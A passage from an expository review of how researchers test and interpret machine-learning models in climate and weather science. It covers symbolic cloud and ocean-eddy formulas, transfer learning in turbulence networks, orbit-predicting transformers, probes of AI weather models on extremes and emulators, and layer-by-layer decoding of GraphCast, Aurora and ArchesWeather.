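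This resembles the swaps that modellers made in CESM2, although here the constants in other schemes changed as well. The tuning also targeted cloud cover in the south-eastern Pacific, so the result off Chile is not an independent test, although the standard scheme had the same target and did worse.

When the team warmed the sea surface by 4 °C, the simulation stayed stable. Cloud tops rose and low cloud decreased outside the polar regions, as many models predict. These results make the formula plausible for a warmer climate, but they don't show whether the changes are the right size.

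### An equation for ocean eddies

Ocean eddies are swirls 10 to 100 km across that carry heat and momentum, and most climate models cannot fully resolve them. Zanna and Bolton (2020), in *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of Ocean Mesoscale Closures*, simulated an idealized square ocean on a 3.75 km grid and smoothed 1,000 snapshots to 30 km. They then calculated the force on the water that a 30 km model would miss as the difference between momentum transport in the smoothed flow and the smoothed momentum transport in the full flow.

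Their library contained products of velocity gradients, restricted to terms that move momentum around without creating any. Sparse regression with one term captured about 20 per cent of the variance in the missing push, and three terms captured about half. Six more terms would have raised the figure to as much as 80 per cent, but Zanna and Bolton kept the shorter version. Its eastward part is:

push = κ × [∂(ζ²)/∂x − ∂(ζD)/∂x + ∂(ζD̃)/∂y]

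ζ is the local spin of the water, and D and D̃ measure how the flow shears and stretches. The search gave each term its own coefficient, but these were similar enough for the team to replace them with a single constant, κ, of −4.87 × 10⁸ m². Data from an ocean with 15 levels produced the same three terms, and a longer version with κ almost twice as large.

The equation closely resembles one that Anstey and Zanna developed from physical reasoning in 2017. Jakhar, Guan and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Closed-form Equations for Subgrid-scale Closures from High-fidelity Data*, offer an explanation for such resemblances. They applied the same kind of search to two-dimensional turbulence and to fluid heated from below, and kept finding a formula that can be derived with a Taylor series. Its constants depended on how they had smoothed the data, not on the fluid.

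If a current speeds up evenly across a grid cell, from 0.1 metres per second at one edge to 0.3 at the other, its average speed is 0.2. The square of that average is 0.04, but the average of the squared speed is 0.0433. The difference is one twelfth of the square of the change in speed across the cell. It comes from averaging alone, so it would be the same for any fluid with these speeds.

The rediscovered formula matched the true small-scale effects with a correlation above 0.95, but simulations that used it were unstable. In two dimensions, the formula transfers no kinetic energy between resolved and unresolved scales, whereas real turbulence transfers energy in both directions. The search selected formulas by how closely they matched the pattern of the small-scale effects, and a small mismatch in that pattern was enough to make the energy transfer wrong.

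When Zanna and Bolton ran their own equation in a simple 30 km ocean model, it improved the model's statistics, but a convolutional network with momentum conservation built in was more stable and came closer to the fine-grid simulation. A later comparison, Ross, Li and colleagues (2022), *Benchmarking of Machine Learning Ocean Subgrid Parameterizations in an Idealized Model*, scored 148 schemes on 19 measures while the schemes were running. According to Grundner and colleagues, an equation from this work performed about as well as neural networks and generalized better, but a person had helped select its terms, and it needed high-order derivatives that a climate model may be unable to supply.

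Oceanographers have since made the 2020 equation usable. *A stable implementation of a data-driven scale-aware mesoscale parameterization* (2023) adds filtering and makes κ depend on the area of each grid cell. Zanna reports in *Data-driven equation discovery ocean model* that this version reduced errors in average currents and energy at several resolutions in MOM6, an ocean model from a US government laboratory.

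The developers could predict a side effect of the change from the formula. Water rotating like a solid disc has the same ζ everywhere and no shear or stretching, so the original equation correctly gives it no push. Once κ varies between cells, the derivatives no longer vanish, and the equation gives the water a small false push.

### Filters inside a turbulence network

Engineers who simulate airflow around a car or through a turbine have the same trouble with small swirls. *Toward a unified data-driven turbulence model through multi-objective learning* (2026) describes a learned model that outperformed existing ones on many standard flows, as well as on a gas turbine diffuser, a generic car and a generic aircraft. Users who need more accuracy for one kind of flow can fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning an ordinary neural network usually means retraining a few layers on a small amount of new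 data, so users have to decide which layers to retrain.

Subel, Guan and colleagues (2023) studied that choice in *Explaining the physics of transfer learning in data-driven turbulence modeling*. Their convolutional network had 11 layers and about a million weights, most of them in sliding filters called kernels, which are 5 × 5 blocks of numbers. The network received a coarse map of a two-dimensional flow and predicted the effect of swirls too small to appear on the map.

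A kernel's Fourier transform shows how strongly it passes waves of each length, which is hard to see from the kernel's numbers. In one dimension, the kernel (¼, ½, ¼) leaves the constant signal 1, 1, 1 unchanged and turns the alternating signal 1, −1, 1 into zero. It is a low-pass filter, which keeps broad patterns and removes fine ones. The kernel (−¼, ½, −¼) does the opposite and is a high-pass filter. When Subel and colleagues grouped the network's kernels by their Fourier transforms, they found low-pass filters, high-pass filters, band-pass filters (which keep a middle range of wavelengths) and Gabor filters (which pick out waves of a certain length and direction).

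They then tried to adapt networks to three new flows, using a tenth of the original amount of data for each. They tested every hidden layer individually and every combination of two or three.

| Original flow | New flow | Best to retrain | Worst single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbulence dying away | Turbulence sustained by a steady force | Layers 2 and 5 | Layer 10, no better than not retraining |
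| Reynolds number (a measure of how turbulent a flow is) of 1,000 | Reynolds number of 100,000 | Layer 2 | Layer 7 |
| Stirred at small scales | Stirred at large scales | Layer 2 | Layer 10, only slightly worse than layer 2 |

With the best layers retrained, the simulations had nearly the right energy at every scale. The common practice, which comes mostly from image classification, is to retrain the layers nearest the output. In the first case, that would not have helped.

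The Fourier transforms suggest why. For all three new flows, the network had to produce different large-scale output. Retraining layer 2 substantially changed only a few of its 4,096 kernels, and most of these went from nearly inactive to clear low-pass filters. Retraining layer 10 produced high-pass or less coherent filters and hardly changed the large-scale part of the network's last latent state.

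Subel and colleagues used the filters to explain the best choice only after finding it by trial and error. To choose in advance, they propose randomly altering one layer's weights and measuring how the error on the new flow changes. The error was lower and varied more smoothly for the shallow layers, which agrees with the trials. But so far the check has been tested only on the three cases that inspired it.

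Retraining a single layer intervenes on one part of the network, so it gives component-level understanding and a partial mechanism. A stricter test would be to write a low-pass filter into layer 2 by hand and leave the rest of the network unchanged. Subel and colleagues don't claim to understand the whole network, because nonlinear steps between the layers mix the filters' effects. The follow-up *Fourier analysis of the physics of transfer learning for data-driven subgrid-scale models* (2025) found the same kinds of filter in other flows, but some kernels passed waves at several separate scales, and grouping the kernels did not fully explain what they did.

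### Rival formulas for the same clouds

Anyone can follow the cloud formula from input to output, change a term and calculate the result, so the formula is a complete mechanistic explanation of itself. It is the kind of model Rudin wants for high-stakes decisions. It is harder to say whether the formula also describes the physical mechanism of clouds, because other formulas fit almost as well.

Grundner and colleagues list a rival formula with one fewer constant and a typical error of 10.3 points instead of 10.2. Its condensate term is nearly identical, but it replaces 0.2g²(g + 3) with 0.36g². When humidity falls by 100 percentage points per kilometre (g = −1), the two versions add similar amounts, 0.40 and 0.36. At g = −3, the chosen formula adds nothing, while the rival adds 3.24, enough to fill the cell with cloud. Such steep gradients are extremely rare in the simulations, so the data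 provide little basis for choosing between the formulas. Yet the team explains the g term as peaking where stratocumulus meets dry air, which is true only of the chosen formula. Nobody knows the correct law of cloud cover, so researchers can't check either formula against it, as they can when they extract equations from a network that predicts orbits.

*Discovering Equations for the Thermodynamics of South Asian Monsoon Precipitation* (2026) ran each search from three random starting points and, where possible, preferred structures that recurred, because these are less likely to be accidents of the search. By that standard, the condensate term deserves more trust than the g term, since it has almost the same form in the six best cloud formulas. But a structure that recurs can still be an artefact of the data. The turbulence formula that Jakhar and colleagues kept finding was a consequence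 of how they had smoothed the flow.

The cloud data have a similar weakness, because even a 2.5 km grid distorts shallow clouds such as stratocumulus. The g term may therefore partly describe errors in the simulation. Removing the term made the formula less accurate on the simulations but no worse on ERA5. However, in ICON, tuning towards observations barely changed the term's coefficient, and the largest improvements came in regions with a lot of low cloud. Modellers could test the term directly by deleting it from ICON, retuning the remaining constants and checking whether the improvement over the Southern Ocean disappears.

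## Accurate predictions without the physical law: orbits and extreme weather

Physicists have known the law behind planetary orbits since Newton, so orbits, unlike clouds, are a good test of whether a network that predicts accurately has also learned the mechanism. Researchers can give the network an unusual task or input and compare its behaviour with the physics, without examining its internals. Similar tests of AI weather models and climate emulators have had mixed results.

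### Ten million solar systems

In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler predicted the planets' positions from the geometry of ellipses, without knowing what kept the planets in orbit. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies and r is the distance between them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a neural network trained on orbits would learn Newton's force law.

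They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at one-week or six-month intervals. They then trained a transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots, to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variance in position. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position.

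Next they fine-tuned the network to predict forces instead of positions. For the planets of our solar system, they supplied the true gravitational force at 1 per cent of the points and had the network predict the rest. Its predictions were inaccurate. In a larger test, they fine-tuned the network on the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems, then used symbolic regression to find a formula linking its predictions to the masses and the distance. They repeated the search on five random samples of predictions.

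| Source of the forces | Formula, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Network, sample 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| Network, sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Network, sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Network, sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Network, sample 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas leave out distance. As a control, the team predicted each force from the two examples with the most similar true masses, positions and velocities. The same search then recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

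Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample. There is good evidence that its predicted forces don't follow Newton's law, but weaker evidence for five separate laws. A single fine-tuned network made all the predictions, and the samples came from the same pool of test systems. The formulas may differ mainly because the search had difficulty fitting scattered numbers.

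The control also received the planet's mass. The network could not work it out from the positions, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit in these simulations. The team tried to compensate by giving the network two force values from each test system. They also trained a second network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which is a better check because the bodies' movements should reveal both masses. The search on this network's predictions returned m₁/exp(r), which does fall with distance but is still not Newton's law.

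### Does fine-tuning show what the original network uses?

Fine-tuning changes a network's weights, so a poor result may be weak evidence about how the original network predicts orbits. The original network might calculate forces that the new training fails to use, or it might use a correct method that doesn't involve forces.

Vafa and colleagues chose fine-tuning partly because a probe cannot show which quantities a network uses, a problem that also arose with soil moisture in streamflow networks. They also note that people adapt such networks to new tasks, so how a network adapts matters in itself. This is a good reason to run the test, but it doesn't settle what the network was doing before fine-tuning.

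In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) offer a partial answer. The original network sorted each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own list of random numbers, so the lists for neighbouring positions were initially unrelated. After training, they used a linear probe to recover the true coordinates from these lists, with an R² of only 0.86. They argue that a network with such a rough representation of position cannot calculate distances reliably, let alone forces. However, the network predicted positions almost perfectly, so its later layers must represent position more precisely than this probe suggests.

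They then trained new, smaller networks on simple elliptical orbits, using plain coordinates instead of bins, and varied how many past positions each network received. Newton's method needs only two:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A network with only two positions has to get the acceleration, and therefore the force, from the planet's location. A network with a hundred positions can fit an ellipse through them and extend the curve, as Kepler did. Linear probes of the two kinds of network gave these approximate R² values:

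| Quantity | Network given 2 positions | Network given 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational force | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| Shape and orientation of the ellipse | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network given a hundred positions predicted orbits more accurately, even though it represented the force less exactly. This makes it plausible that the original network also relied on something like Kepler's geometry. But the evidence comes from probes rather than interventions, and Liu and colleagues examined only the original network's coordinate lists, so what its later layers calculate is still unknown.

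### Idealized disturbances in an AI weather model

The atmosphere has no single formula to recover, but meteorologists know how it should respond to certain simple disturbances. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, tried four of them on Pangu-Weather, the Huawei network that ECMWF later evaluated. They started from an average winter or summer atmosphere, which is smoother than any real day in the training data. Left alone, the network would change this average state, so they subtracted the change at every step:

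next state = N(current state) − [N(average) − average] + added heating

N stands for the network. Without a disturbance, the atmosphere stays at its average, so anything that develops must come from the disturbance.

| Disturbance | Expected from theory and earlier studies | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, steady heating over the tropical western Pacific | Winds converge near the heating, and waves spread towards the poles | Both appeared, and the waves grew for 20 days |
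| A trough of low pressure high over the North Pacific in winter | Storms with fronts develop and spread downstream | Both happened, and development was much weaker in summer |
| A dip in the 500 hPa pressure surface, with no wind | Air flows towards the dip, then turns to circle it | The wind turned over about six hours |
| A low-pressure system in the subtropical Atlantic in late summer | It becomes a hurricane only if it starts strong enough and has moist air | Systems deeper than about 5 hPa intensified, but a strong one with no humidity decayed |

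The third test is perhaps the hardest, because real weather outside the tropics almost never has a large dip in pressure without wind. After an hour, air was moving towards the low at about 5 metres per second. After three hours it had reached 10 metres per second and was turning clockwise, and by six hours it blew almost parallel to the contours of the dip. This timing is reasonable, because the Earth's rotation would turn a pendulum's swing through a right angle in about nine hours at that latitude.

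Hakim and Masanam had expected a local disturbance to affect the whole globe at once, since nothing in the training prevents it. They concluded that the network had encoded realistic physics. The agreement is qualitative, though, and they did not run a physics-based model on the same disturbances for comparison. They also found a small flaw in Pangu-Weather, which consists of four separately trained networks for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. The wind's rate of change jumped when the forecast switched from one network to another.

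### Taking the strongest cyclones out of the training data

The starting states in those tests were artificial, but the training data contained many real hurricanes. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed the strong ones. They trained separate versions of FourCastNet on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015: one with all the data, one with no tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above, and others that lacked such storms only in the North Atlantic or only in the western Pacific. They then tested each version on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

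All the versions were about equally accurate for global weather, so an ordinary benchmark would not have shown the difference between them. The version trained without any strong cyclones could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms, which means it had not learned to extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones. The versions trained without strong storms in one ocean basin still had some skill at forecasting them there, so what they learned from Pacific typhoons evidently carried over to Atlantic hurricanes, and vice versa.

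This is a much cleaner test than waiting for an unusual storm, because the researchers controlled the network's training data, but it covers only one early design. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluated three newer models on 178 tropical cyclones and found that the ones in operational use improved on existing forecasts in several respects. However, the newer models were trained on a record that includes strong cyclones, so nobody can tell whether they would extrapolate better than FourCastNet until someone retrains them without those storms.

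### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Record-breaking weather can be used to test AI models without retraining them. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found the most extreme temperatures and winds in ERA5 for every location and calendar month from 1979 to 2017, then collected later values that were more extreme. For 2020, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each grid point and time separately.

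The team compared HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, with three neural networks: Pangu-Weather, FuXi and Google DeepMind's GraphCast. Over all land and all days, GraphCast and FuXi were better than HRES on temperature at most lead times, and all three networks were better on wind. For record-breaking events, HRES had smaller errors at nearly every lead time. The networks predicted too few records, and made hot records too cool and cold records too warm. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues compare this pattern to a soft cap on the output, and see it as strong evidence of a structural problem with extrapolation.

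Two studies from October 2026 dispute that conclusion: *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues) and *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues). Both start from the fact that the networks in the earlier comparison issue a single forecast. Training them to minimise squared error teaches them to predict the average of the possible futures. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 37 or 43 °C and the record is 41 °C. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 40 °C, which is below the record despite a 50% chance of breaking it.

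This explains why the networks predicted too few records and why their underestimates grew with the margin. It doesn't fully explain why HRES did better. A physics-based run follows one possible future, so in this example it would predict 37 degrees half the time and 43 the other half. On days that reached 43, its root-mean-square error would be 4.2 degrees, compared with 3 for the constant forecast of 40.

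The choice of reference data probably accounts for more of the gap. In the main comparison, Zhang and colleagues scored the networks against ERA5 but scored HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, its own estimate of the current weather. They also scored HRES and operational versions of two networks against that analysis, and HRES still did better. But when Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison, the ranking for temperature depended on the reference. In forecasts of heat and cold records two days ahead, all three networks had smaller errors than HRES when scored against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when scored against the operational analysis. For the strength of record winds, HRES was better with either reference.

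### Newer models that forecast a range of outcomes

The newest AI weather models produce ensembles, so researchers can measure the probability a model gives to a record instead of checking whether its average forecast exceeds the record. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on records set in 2022, using a score that counts both missed records and false alarms. Measured against ERA5, the AI ensembles' error scores two days ahead were 18 to 34 per cent lower than ECMWF's for heat and 34 to 41 per cent lower for cold. At ten days, they were 2 to 10 per cent lower for heat and 9 to 17 per cent lower for cold. Three of the four AI ensembles were also better on wind at the record threshold, and the fourth, a deliberately small model, was clearly worse.

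The AI advantage for heat grew to between 55 and 62 per cent for a threshold two standard deviations beyond the old record. This is limited evidence of good extrapolation, because only 28 cases in the year crossed that threshold and much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The physics-based ensemble had predicted such extremes about eight times too often. On the 28 cases, Google's WeatherNext 2 scored 18 per cent worse than the physics-based ensemble across the full range of its predictions.

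Wessel and colleagues focused on heat, with ECMWF's operational analysis as the reference. They found that 39 to 45 per cent of the records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble. The figure was 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21 per cent for WeatherGen, an operational version of Google DeepMind's GenCast. A routine statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's misses to 9 to 16 per cent, so most of them came from bias and too narrow a spread, which are easy to correct. The AI ensembles still scored better overall than the corrected version. They also did better against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, although results against ERA5 were mixed.

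The newer models have largely overturned the earlier result for record heat, but wind is less settled. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 studies and found that AI models mostly did better on temperature extremes and cyclone tracks, while physics-based models tended to estimate the intensity of events better. It also found that physics-based models still did better on record-breaking events, but the formal review excluded preprints, so it did not cover the October results.

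Good forecasts of record-breaking weather don't prove that a model can extrapolate, as both October studies acknowledge. A temperature that breaks the record in London may be ordinary in Madrid, and a network trained on global data has Madrid's temperatures in its training set. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, perhaps because the storm resembled past extremes elsewhere. That explanation is consistent with the transfer between ocean basins in the cyclone experiment.

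### Climate emulators with warmer seas or more carbon dioxide

A warmer climate removes some of that help, because conditions across the whole planet shift away from the training data at once. The most thoroughly tested emulator is ACE, from the Allen Institute for AI. It uses the spherical version of the Fourier transform that Bonev and colleagues developed. ACE predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state, incoming sunlight, sea ice and sea-surface temperature, as described in *Reanalysis-based Global Radiative Response to Sea Surface Temperature Patterns* (2025). Some versions also receive the carbon dioxide concentration.

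A network cannot easily learn what each input does from the historical record, because carbon dioxide and sea temperature rose together. Suppose that in the training data the sea warms by 1 °C for every 100 parts per million of added carbon dioxide, and the air over land warms by 1.5 °C. The network could multiply the sea's warming by 1.5 or the added carbon dioxide by 0.015, and both rules would fit the data perfectly. If a researcher raises the sea temperature input by 4 °C and holds carbon dioxide constant, the first rule predicts 6 °C of warming over land and the second predicts none.

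Something like this seems to have happened in ACE. A 2026 intercomparison of AI climate emulators gave the models only observed sea temperatures and sea ice, not carbon dioxide levels. *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026) reports that the ACE version in the comparison did not properly reproduce the historical warming trend near the surface, while NeuralGCM, ArchesWeatherGen and a third emulator captured most of it. ACE versions that did receive carbon dioxide appeared to rely on its steady rise more than on the sea data. The streamflow networks may have had a similar problem when they mixed up the effects of temperature and sunlight.

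Tests with larger changes exposed other faults. In *ACE2-SOM*, Clark, Watt-Meyer and colleagues (2024) connected ACE to a simple ocean that stores heat but has no currents. When carbon dioxide rose gradually, the emulator was accurate except for abrupt shifts in the stratosphere. When they quadrupled carbon dioxide at once, the atmosphere warmed too fast because the emulator did not conserve energy. The final climate was still correct, so checking only that would have missed the error.

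The developers have since trained a version on simulations in which carbon dioxide and sea temperature vary independently, and added a constraint that conserves energy. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (2026) reports that this version accurately emulates both an abrupt quadrupling of carbon dioxide and historical seas warmed by 4 °C, where earlier versions behaved unphysically. These conditions are now closer to its training data. Because that data came from a physics-based model, the emulator inherits the model's errors. Planners can use it to approximate the model's results quickly, but not to check them independently.

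A stable emulator can also be inaccurate. *Transfer Learning for Emulating Ocean Climate Variability across CO2 forcing* (2024) took three ocean emulators trained on a pre-industrial climate and tested them with the atmosphere from a simulation with doubled carbon dioxide. All three remained stable but made the ocean too cold.

### Different mechanisms with the same behaviour

A failed test can rule out a mechanism. If an emulator had learned the right separate responses to carbon dioxide and sea temperature, it would not break down when researchers changed one without the other. The test has to be fair, as the dispute over weather records shows, and even a clear failure doesn't identify the cause, which might be a layer, a missing input or the way developers trained the network.

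Passing a test rules out only the mechanisms that would have failed it. Pangu-Weather's results show that it doesn't spread every disturbance around the globe at once or ignore humidity when it forecasts hurricanes. They don't show why the dry storm decayed. The network may represent the heat released by condensing water, which drives real hurricanes, or it may have learned that low-pressure systems in dry air don't grow. Either would produce the same result, just as the two snowmelt models give the same answer in March.

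More tests would narrow the possible explanations, but each test covers only the conditions that somebody thought to try. The emulators NeuralGCM and ArchesWeatherGen both captured the historical warming trend, but only NeuralGCM calculates the movement of air from known equations, so they cannot have succeeded for the same internal reason. To find the reason in a particular network, researchers have to change something inside it. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) did this with a feature for tropical cyclones in GraphCast, in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*.

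## Decoding the forecast layer by layer in AI weather models

Researchers can also study a weather model's internals by looking at its forecast partway through the calculation. Meteorologists in Munich did this for GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather by turning the models' latent states between input and output into weather maps.

### Encoder, processor and decoder

In all three models, an encoder turns the current weather into a latent state, a series of processor blocks revises that state, and a decoder turns the result into a forecast.

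*GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that starts from the weather now and six hours ago at about a million grid points. The encoder condenses this into 512 numbers at each of 40,962 nodes, which are points spread evenly over the globe. In each of 16 processor blocks, the nodes exchange information along short and long links. The decoder then calculates how much each variable will change over the next six hours, and the model adds that change to the current weather.

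ArchesWeather and Microsoft's Aurora are both transformers. According to *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* (2026), Aurora's blocks exchange information only within local windows of the map. ArchesWeather also uses windows, but Couairon, Lessig and colleagues (*ArchesWeather*, 2024) added a step that lets every height in a column of air interact at once. Training their model takes roughly a hundredth of the computation needed for either of the others.

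| | GraphCast | Aurora | ArchesWeather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 36.7 million | 1.3 billion | 89 million |
| Grid spacing | 0.25° | 0.25° | 1.5° |
| Length of one forecast step | 6 hours | 6 hours | 24 hours |
| Processor blocks | 16 | 48 | 32 |
| Grid inside the processor | the same throughout | coarsens twice, then refines twice | coarsens once, then refines once |

Every block adds an increment to the latent state that it receives:

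Xᵢ₊₁ = Xᵢ + Fᵢ(Xᵢ)

Xᵢ is the latent state after i blocks, so X₀ is the encoder's output, and Fᵢ is the calculation in the next block. Because each block adds to the state, it makes sense to ask what the forecast would be if the model stopped after five blocks. Halfway through GraphCast's processor, the latent state is an unfinished forecast for six hours ahead, rather than a finished one for three hours ahead, because the blocks are not steps in time.

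### Translating an unfinished forecast

The simplest way to see an unfinished forecast is to send the middle latent state straight to the decoder. Researchers first tried this method, called the logit lens, on language models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues found it unreliable for several of those models (*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, 2023). Beylich, Tempest and colleagues report that it also fails for weather models (*Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, 2026). Their directly decoded maps contained unphysically large values and traces of the models' meshes and windows.

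The failure has two causes. The increments don't average to zero, so the state drifts away from its starting point as they accumulate. The network can also store the same information in different combinations of numbers at different depths (a change of basis). Suppose the decoder reads temperature from the first number and humidity from the second, but after block 4 the network stores them in the opposite order, with 5 added to each. A state of (8, 6) then means a temperature of 1 and a humidity of 3, but the decoder would output a temperature of 8 and a humidity of 6.

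Swapping the two numbers and subtracting 5 would solve the problem. Belrose and colleagues had introduced a general version of this correction for language models, called a translator, and the Munich group adapted it:

translated state = Wᵢ Xᵢ + bᵢ

The matrix Wᵢ corrects the basis, and the list of numbers bᵢ corrects the offset. Beylich and colleagues call the whole procedure intermediate decoding. GraphCast needs 16 translators, one for the encoder's output and one for each block except the last. Each translator applies the same Wᵢ and bᵢ everywhere on the globe, so it cannot move information from one place to another.

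Aurora and ArchesWeather are harder to translate because their grids change. They also have skip connections, which carry a detailed early state past the middle blocks and return it near the end. The team kept these connections and the models' own refining steps, and chained up to three translators. A single translator that went straight to the end did worse because it lost the fine detail in the skip connections.

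The data were latent states from forecasts for the whole of 2020: 1,462 from GraphCast, 1,464 from Aurora and 1,456 from ArchesWeather. About four fifths were used for training and the rest for validation. Training minimised the squared difference between the translated state and the same model's later latent state, without using the weather that actually followed. A GraphCast translator has about 263,000 trainable parameters, while its training forecasts contain about 48 million node states, so it is unlikely to have memorised them.

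With the translators in place, individual numbers in the latent state, called channels, changed smoothly rather than abruptly from block to block. Translation also made the way channels varied together much more similar across depths, though less so in ArchesWeather. Some of this would be expected, because training pushed every translated state towards a later one. Beylich and colleagues caution that a few highly variable directions can dominate the comparison and hide changes in less variable but physically important ones.

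### A first forecast without the processor

The team decoded 48 forecasts from 2020 at every depth and compared the results with ERA5. They measured error relative to persistence, a forecast that the weather will stay as it is:

relative error = squared error of the decoded forecast / squared error of persistence

The most surprising result was that decoding the translated X₀ without the processor gave a forecast clearly better than persistence. This improvement was larger than that from any single later block.

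| Encoder and decoder only | GraphCast | Aurora | ArchesWeather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative error, most variables | 30–70% | 50–85% | 60–80% |
| Correlation with the full model's predicted change in 500 hPa geopotential | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| The same for temperature 2 m above ground | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

The 500 hPa geopotential measures the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface. The correlations compare changes from the current weather. This is a stricter test than comparing whole maps, because two maps for the same day would look alike even if both forecasts were poor. The first row is less suitable for comparing models because ArchesWeather forecasts a full day ahead.

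A decent forecast is possible at this stage because the models have two recent weather states for each location and some information about its surroundings. If a low-pressure system has moved 300 km east in the past six hours, it is reasonable to guess that it will move another 300 km in the next six. The models also receive the location, time of day and season. The first decoded forecasts from GraphCast and Aurora even contained the atmosphere's twice-daily pressure tide.

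GraphCast probably scores high for temperature near the ground because its decoder still receives information about sunlight when the processor is skipped. The model's inputs include the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere, both now and at the time of the forecast. In Lam and colleagues' equations, the decoder receives each grid point's encoded inputs directly as well as through the mesh, and skipping the processor doesn't affect the direct route.

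This makes every decoded GraphCast map harder to interpret, because some of what it shows may come from the direct route instead of the latent state. An engineer could measure that share by replacing the latent state with its average, leaving the direct route in place, and checking how much skill remains.

### Does the translator do some of the forecasting?

Beylich and colleagues conclude that the encoded state is already a first prediction, not just a compressed version of the input. But the trained translator might be making that prediction. Suppose the pressure at one place was 1,004 hPa six hours ago and is 1,000 hPa now. A persistence forecast would be 1,000 hPa. If the encoded state merely stores both readings, the translator can calculate 2 × 1,000 − 1,004 = 996 hPa, because this is only a weighted sum. If the pressure keeps falling, the decoded forecast will beat persistence even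 though the encoder has predicted nothing.

The choice of training target offers some protection against translators learning more than the model has. Belrose and colleagues argue that training a translator to match a network's own output does not encourage it to learn anything beyond what the network has learned. Training on real weather could have taught these translators to correct the model's mistakes, but they were trained to match one of the model's later latent states instead. That state already contains much of the forecast, so training rewards a translator for finding any shortcut to it, including extrapolations that the model itself performs only in later blocks.

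The translators can add only a limited amount because they can't combine information from different nodes or perform nonlinear calculations. Yet the forecast error fell with every additional block, except for a slight rise at the end of Aurora's first stage. The processor must therefore contribute a great deal that a translator cannot. This evidence is weaker for the first forecast, where simple extrapolation could achieve the most.

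Two comparisons would help separate the encoder's contribution from the translator's. One is with a forecast that extrapolates from the two input states at each location, which is harder to beat than persistence. The other is with a translator fitted to an encoder with random weights, similar to the untrained network that would have been a stricter control for the soil moisture probe. If this translator's first forecast were nearly as good, little of the original forecast's accuracy could be attributed to the trained encoder.

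### Large patterns first, small ones later

The team subtracted each decoded map from the next to see what each block adds. In an example from GraphCast, the first blocks made smooth changes of up to about 30 metres to the height of the 500 hPa surface, while late blocks made detailed changes of up to about 4 metres. The largest changes to the wind 10 metres above ground shrank from 4.7 to 1.3 metres per second. Several blocks in turn sharpened the same weather fronts near Greenland and Iceland.

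A spectrum measures this progression by splitting each map of changes into waves. Wavenumber ℓ is roughly the number of waves that fit around the globe, and P(ℓ) is the strength of the changes at that scale. The team calculated an average wavenumber for every block:

average wavenumber = Σ ℓP(ℓ) / Σ P(ℓ)

A higher value means smaller patterns. Half a wavelength is about 20,000 km divided by ℓ, so the averages translate into approximate sizes:

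| | First change | Last change |
|---|---|---|
| 500 hPa geopotential, GraphCast | 13 (1,500 km) | 71 (280 km) |
| 500 hPa geopotential, Aurora | 27 (740 km) | 107 (190 km) |
| 500 hPa geopotential, ArchesWeather | 12 (1,700 km) | 25 (800 km) |
| 10 m wind, GraphCast | 50 (400 km) | 69 (290 km) |
| 10 m wind, Aurora | 72 (280 km) | 357 (56 km) |
| 10 m wind, ArchesWeather | 18 (1,100 km) | 37 (540 km) |

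The first change in each row comes from the encoder and decoder alone. The progression is smooth in GraphCast. In the other two models, the changes grow again at the start of each stage, where the model switches grids, and then shrink. Aurora also returns briefly to larger patterns when it moves to its coarsest grid. The variables improve in a similar order in all three models. Pressure is already fairly accurate in the first forecast and improves quickly, while humidity improves most near the end.

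The translators could exaggerate this pattern. Their training minimises squared error, so they tend to predict averages, as did the single-forecast models that predicted too few weather records. Averaging blurs small details whose position is still uncertain, so a map from an early layer could look smooth even if the model were working on every scale at once.

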